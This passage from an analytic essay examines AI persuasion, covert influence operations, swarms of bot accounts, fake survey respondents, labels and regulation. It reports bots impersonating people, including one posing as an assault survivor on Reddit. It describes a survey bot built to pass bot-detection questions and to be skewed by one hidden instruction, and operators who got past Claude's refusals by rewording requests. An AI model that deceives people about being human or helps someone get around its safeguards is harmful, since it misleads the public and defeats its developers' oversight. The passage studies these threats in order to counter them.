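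The researchers couldn't tell people which comments came from a bot without ruining the test of whether they would notice. But they could have asked the moderators first, or recruited members who agreed to encounter bots at some point without knowing when. They also didn't need a bot to pose as a survivor of sexual assault to find out whether people would notice it.

### Who uses AI to influence people

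Some political campaigns now use chatbots to talk to voters, although the companies that sell this service say their clients are reluctant to discuss it in public. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes American companies that train bots to text voters in the voice of a candidate. A human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when someone replies. One company, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, some lasting hours. In the same conversations in which they try to persuade voters, the bots record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this information to plan later messages.

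Covert influence operations try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case involving conversation, in which someone using Claude cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. They had good reason to trust the person they thought they were talking to, and anything they revealed could have put them in danger.

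Most of the documented operations use AI to write posts and articles instead. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. The articles supported different political sides in different places, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. A Turkish technology company sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake accounts and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

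Operators of a Russian campaign used ChatGPT to promote a supposed institute of experts in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). They also generated replies to real users of the newsletter site Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute. The replies looked like conversation but were closer to advertising. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably from China, that campaigned against new data centers in the United States.

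Anthropic reports that most of the content it found from these operations drew little or no genuine engagement. The exceptions mostly involved state media, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast Russian talking points every day. The station already had listeners, and Claude only made its scripts cheaper to write.

That record probably makes such operations look somewhat less effective than they are. Anthropic and OpenAI can catch only people who use their services, so they miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. They also sometimes close accounts before an operation has had time to build an audience. An operation that hides well may be both more successful and less likely to appear in a report.

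#### Many accounts with one operator

A group of bots can make an opinion look popular as well as argue for it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about "swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a shared goal with little human supervision. Each account keeps its own identity and memory, words its posts differently, and adapts to how people respond. Older botnets were often easy to detect because their accounts posted the same text at the same time, which a swarm can avoid.

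A swarm would work by making people think that many others had reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose someone has no idea whether a local water company has hidden a leak, so they start at even odds. Five strangers say that it has, and each of them is right 60% of the time about such things. If they formed their opinions independently, each one multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5:

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, or a probability of about 88%

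If one operator runs all five accounts, their comments count as a single opinion, and the probability is only 60%. If that operator is lying, the comments aren't evidence at all. The reader sees the same five comments in every case.

Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as possible, and they discuss Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which didn't work very well. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes some of the campaign's limits, because it relied on paid people to write posts by hand. But cheaper writing wouldn't by itself have brought more of the posts to the other 99% of users.

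Some influence operations seem to target chatbots instead of people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of sites that hardly anyone visits, apparently so that AI companies' software will collect them as training data. If that works, the operators can reach chatbot users without building an audience of their own.

### Fake answers in opinion polls

Polls are another way for people to find out what others think, and bots could distort them too. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to complete online surveys. It gives each fake respondent an age, income, education and home state, and stores earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It also imitates mouse movements and types one key at a time, with occasional typos.

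The program made only 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models were supposed to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

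Westwood then added one sentence telling the program never to answer negatively about China. The share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%.

In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change who was ahead. The numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of 1 percentage point is a lead of 16 people:

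0.01 × 1,600 = 16

Seventeen fake answers for the other candidate would reverse the poll's result, whether they came from a language model or from 17 people paid to lie. Close polls were already fragile, but language models add a new risk because someone could use them to produce convincing answers cheaply.

An attacker would still have to get fake respondents into the poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that Westwood tested a program that already had a link to the survey. Companies that run survey panels track each member's identity, device and behavior over time, and a fake member would have to pass these checks repeatedly. They also object that Westwood did not release the code. One co-author works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but they are right that no one has shown the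 attack working inside a real panel. Westwood acknowledges that polls which recruit people by postal address are probably immune.

The dispute also matters for the evidence on persuasion, because many of those experiments recruited people through Prolific or similar companies. In a repeat of an experiment on support for military strikes, Westwood's program correctly guessed the study's purpose in 85% of trials with one version and 96% with the other. Bots like this could report changes of opinion that no person had experienced. Hackenburg and colleagues blocked copying and pasting in their contests to keep out AI-written text, but this wouldn't stop a program that types each letter. There is no evidence that bots have caused the main results, which have appeared in many different samples.

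### Whether people stop believing genuine messages

The fifth premise has the least evidence. Schroeder and colleagues argue that trust in websites and their users will fall further when people realize how much online speech may come from AI. They don't measure this, and they expect some people to turn to smaller groups or professional journalism instead. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) still treats the effects of mass-produced AI content as a topic to be researched.

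There is better evidence that people mistake each other for machines. Whenever an interrogator in Jones and Bergen's game picked GPT-4.5 as the human, they also decided that a real person was the machine. In the experiments on AI and human advisers, 53% of people with a human adviser thought they had been talking to an AI.

Suspicion can do more harm than the bots themselves when bots are rare. Imagine a forum with 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are bots, and a reader who judges both people and bots correctly 80% of the time. The reader will suspect 40 of the 50 bots, but also 20% of the 950 people, which is 190. The share of suspects who are real people is:

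190 ÷ (190 + 40) ≈ 83%

These mistakes don't show that people trust genuine messages less than they used to, because interrogators in a Turing test have to call one of the two players a machine. The Reddit experiment suggests that people on a real forum may not even consider whether a writer is a machine.

That experiment could have tested this directly. Thousands of people suddenly learned that some of the members they had been debating, perhaps including one who had described being raped, were bots. Researchers could have compared how members treated strangers before and after the announcement, ideally alongside a similar forum that had no bots. In a randomized version, they would tell only some people about bots on a site, then compare how much each group believed messages from real users.

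Such a test would also have to distinguish a loss of trust from better judgment. If half of the product reviews on a site are fake, people ought to trust them less. The loss of trust becomes a problem when people trust real and fake reviews equally less, or when they stop reading reviews altogether.

Dishonest people can also exploit doubt, as when a politician caught on a recording says that AI made it. Researchers call this tactic the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, accept that there is limited evidence for this but note that the tactic doesn't depend on AI. Donald Trump questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" tape was authentic years before anyone could generate a convincing fake with a chatbot. Simon and his colleagues think people's loyalty to a politician matters more than whether a fake is technically possible.

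### Why cheap propaganda may change little

Simon, Altay and Mercier also dispute the fourth premise. They argue that misinformation was already easy to produce and that most of it goes unread. A small group of very active users consumes most of what does get read, largely because they want to, while the average person gets news from a few well-known outlets. People's attention is limited, so generating more false articles doesn't bring a matching increase in readers.

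They also argue that most people see far less false content than reliable content. To tip the balance by improving quality, AI would have to increase the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. If someone reads one false article for every 50 reliable ones, a 2% increase in the influence of each reliable article would offset a doubling of the false one's influence.

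The campaign texts show why reaching people can matter more than persuading them. Suppose that Vector Political's 2.5 million texts went to different people, that 25,000 of them had a conversation, and that each conversation moved opinions by 10 points. The average change among everyone who got a text would be:

(25,000 ÷ 2,500,000) × 10 = 0.1 points

A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this to 0.2 points, while getting 10% of people to talk, instead of 1%, would raise it to 1 point. The people who reply to a campaign's text may already support the candidate.

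*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with newer evidence. It predicts that most people will still follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. According to the paper, AI will help most where an organization previously lacked the staff to produce content or monitor people, and where a government can build its own views into the models.

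#### What the objection leaves out

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots would pose as real people, form relationships with others and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". The cloned activist's account shows that someone has now tried something close to it, although one case is weak evidence of how common or successful such attempts are.

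Limited attention is also a weaker objection when people start the conversation themselves. A propaganda article has to compete for readers, but hundreds of millions of people already bring their questions to chatbots, so whoever controls a popular one has an audience that no fake news site could attract. That audience doesn't guarantee influence, though, as the everyday assistant that slipped political arguments into its replies for eight weeks had little effect.

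Small average effects can hide serious harm to a few people. An operation that extracts the names of ten dissidents needs only a few conversations, and no opinion poll would detect it. The objection also rests mostly on evidence from rich democracies with strong news media, as those who raise it acknowledge, and a fake newsroom may do more damage in a country that has few real ones.

So far, though, the critics have the stronger argument about public opinion in countries with many reliable sources. AI has made propaganda cheaper to write and, in conversation, more persuasive, but no one has shown that it has made large numbers of people want to listen.

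### Labels on AI messages

Since people can't recognize AI-written messages, the most obvious remedy is to label them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers randomly told some people that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

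The messages changed views by 9.74 points on average, and labels saying who had written them made no significant difference. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so few could have overlooked it.

This is reasonable if the arguments are good. A label identifying the author doesn't show whether a claim is true, so it does little about false claims. It may even mislead people. The Debrief describes a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

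Disclosure can work better when it reveals the operator's purpose, as it did when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions. A campaign's text could therefore say "I'm an AI, and my job is to win your vote for Smith" instead of only "I'm an AI", though covert operators would disclose neither their purpose nor their use of AI.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

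Websites could also require users to prove that they are human. In the simplest version, each user uploads a passport, which would be dangerous for someone like the Iranian activist. In a less intrusive version, a separate office or company confirms once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. The website can check that the credential is genuine and that nobody has already used it to open an account there, without learning the person's name.

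This would make manipulation harder than a label would, because it limits how many accounts one operator can run. A thousand fake accounts would require a thousand people willing to lend or sell their credentials. That would make it harder to create the illusion of many independent voices. It would also help protect surveys, where Rothschild and colleagues already count lasting identities among the panels' main defenses.

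A credential can't show who writes the messages, because its holder can paste in everything a chatbot produces, as the Zurich researchers could have done with accounts in their own names. People who lack documents might lose access, and whoever issues the credentials would gain power over who may speak. A small forum might reasonably decide that these problems are worse than having a few bots.

### What websites can do

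Website operators can detect patterns that individual readers can't. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles about a conflict in Africa within three minutes of each other, and used the same hosting. Schroeder and colleagues want website operators to look continuously for such signs of coordination and let outsiders audit the results. They also propose an "AI shield", a filter that users could turn on to label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm.

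Websites that look for coordinated posting don't have to decide which opinions are true. But real people coordinate too, for example when a union asks its members to post about a strike on the same morning. Websites that applied a strict detector would silence some of them, while operators of fake accounts would learn to vary their timing. Websites also have a financial reason not to search thoroughly, since fake accounts inflate their user and activity numbers.

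Rules alone accomplish little without detection. ChangeMyView's moderators and Reddit both objected to the Zurich experiment, but neither discovered it while it was running.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation and disclosure separately. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

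These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The requirement of significant harm leaves a lot out. A bot that talks a lonely person out of their savings would probably meet it, but one that uses false statistics to move a voter's opinion by a few points might not, even if it does the same to a million voters.

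Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The companies must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

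The EU duty to tell people they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to add the machine-readable marks. It also delayed separate rules for high-risk systems for longer, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

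Article 50 requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, but not what its operator has told it to achieve. Judging by the experiments on labels, this disclosure should help people know they are talking to a machine without making them much harder to persuade.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, though some states have their own laws. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* mentions two labeling bills that Congress considered in 2023 but didn't pass. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. According to Javaid, campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose in the first message if a virtual assistant is texting, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule for AI-generated election information.

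Such laws work best against campaigns and companies that can be identified and have something to lose. Another law is unlikely to stop the people who run covert influence operations, because they already lie about who they are. The laws may matter most to the bots' human competitors. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional political texting company, told Javaid that a disclaimer makes AI texting "a lot better" but defeats its purpose, because voters are supposed to feel that they are talking with a person.

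### What AI developers do

AI companies can intervene earlier, before a message reaches anyone, but they differ on whether persuasion is among the most serious dangers of their models. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to measure before releasing a model. The April 2025 version removed persuasion from that list and left it to rules on how models should behave and what customers may use them for, such as limits on political campaigning. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that can trigger extra safeguards under its Frontier Safety Framework.

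Testing a model before release can show how well it persuades or manipulates people, but the ability to persuade is hard to separate from the ability to explain things well. With rules on use, the company can treat a charity's appeal differently from a fake newsroom, but it has to find out who is behind the account.

Anthropic's cases show how determined operators respond to refusals. When Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, the operator reworded refused requests until they no longer sounded like defamation. In both cases, the refusals only slowed the work, and closing the accounts stopped it.

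Someone who loses an account can switch to a model they run themselves, and even a small model can be persuasive with extra training. Stricter rules at the large companies would therefore most affect operators who need the best models or lack the skill to run their own.

They would also give those companies more influence. If campaigns on all sides depend on a few models, Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the developers can favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A user whose request was declined couldn't tell whether the chatbot was following a rule against promoting false claims about vaccines or one against criticizing the company's favorite candidate. Publishing the rules, and letting outsiders test whether the models follow them, would make it easier to tell.
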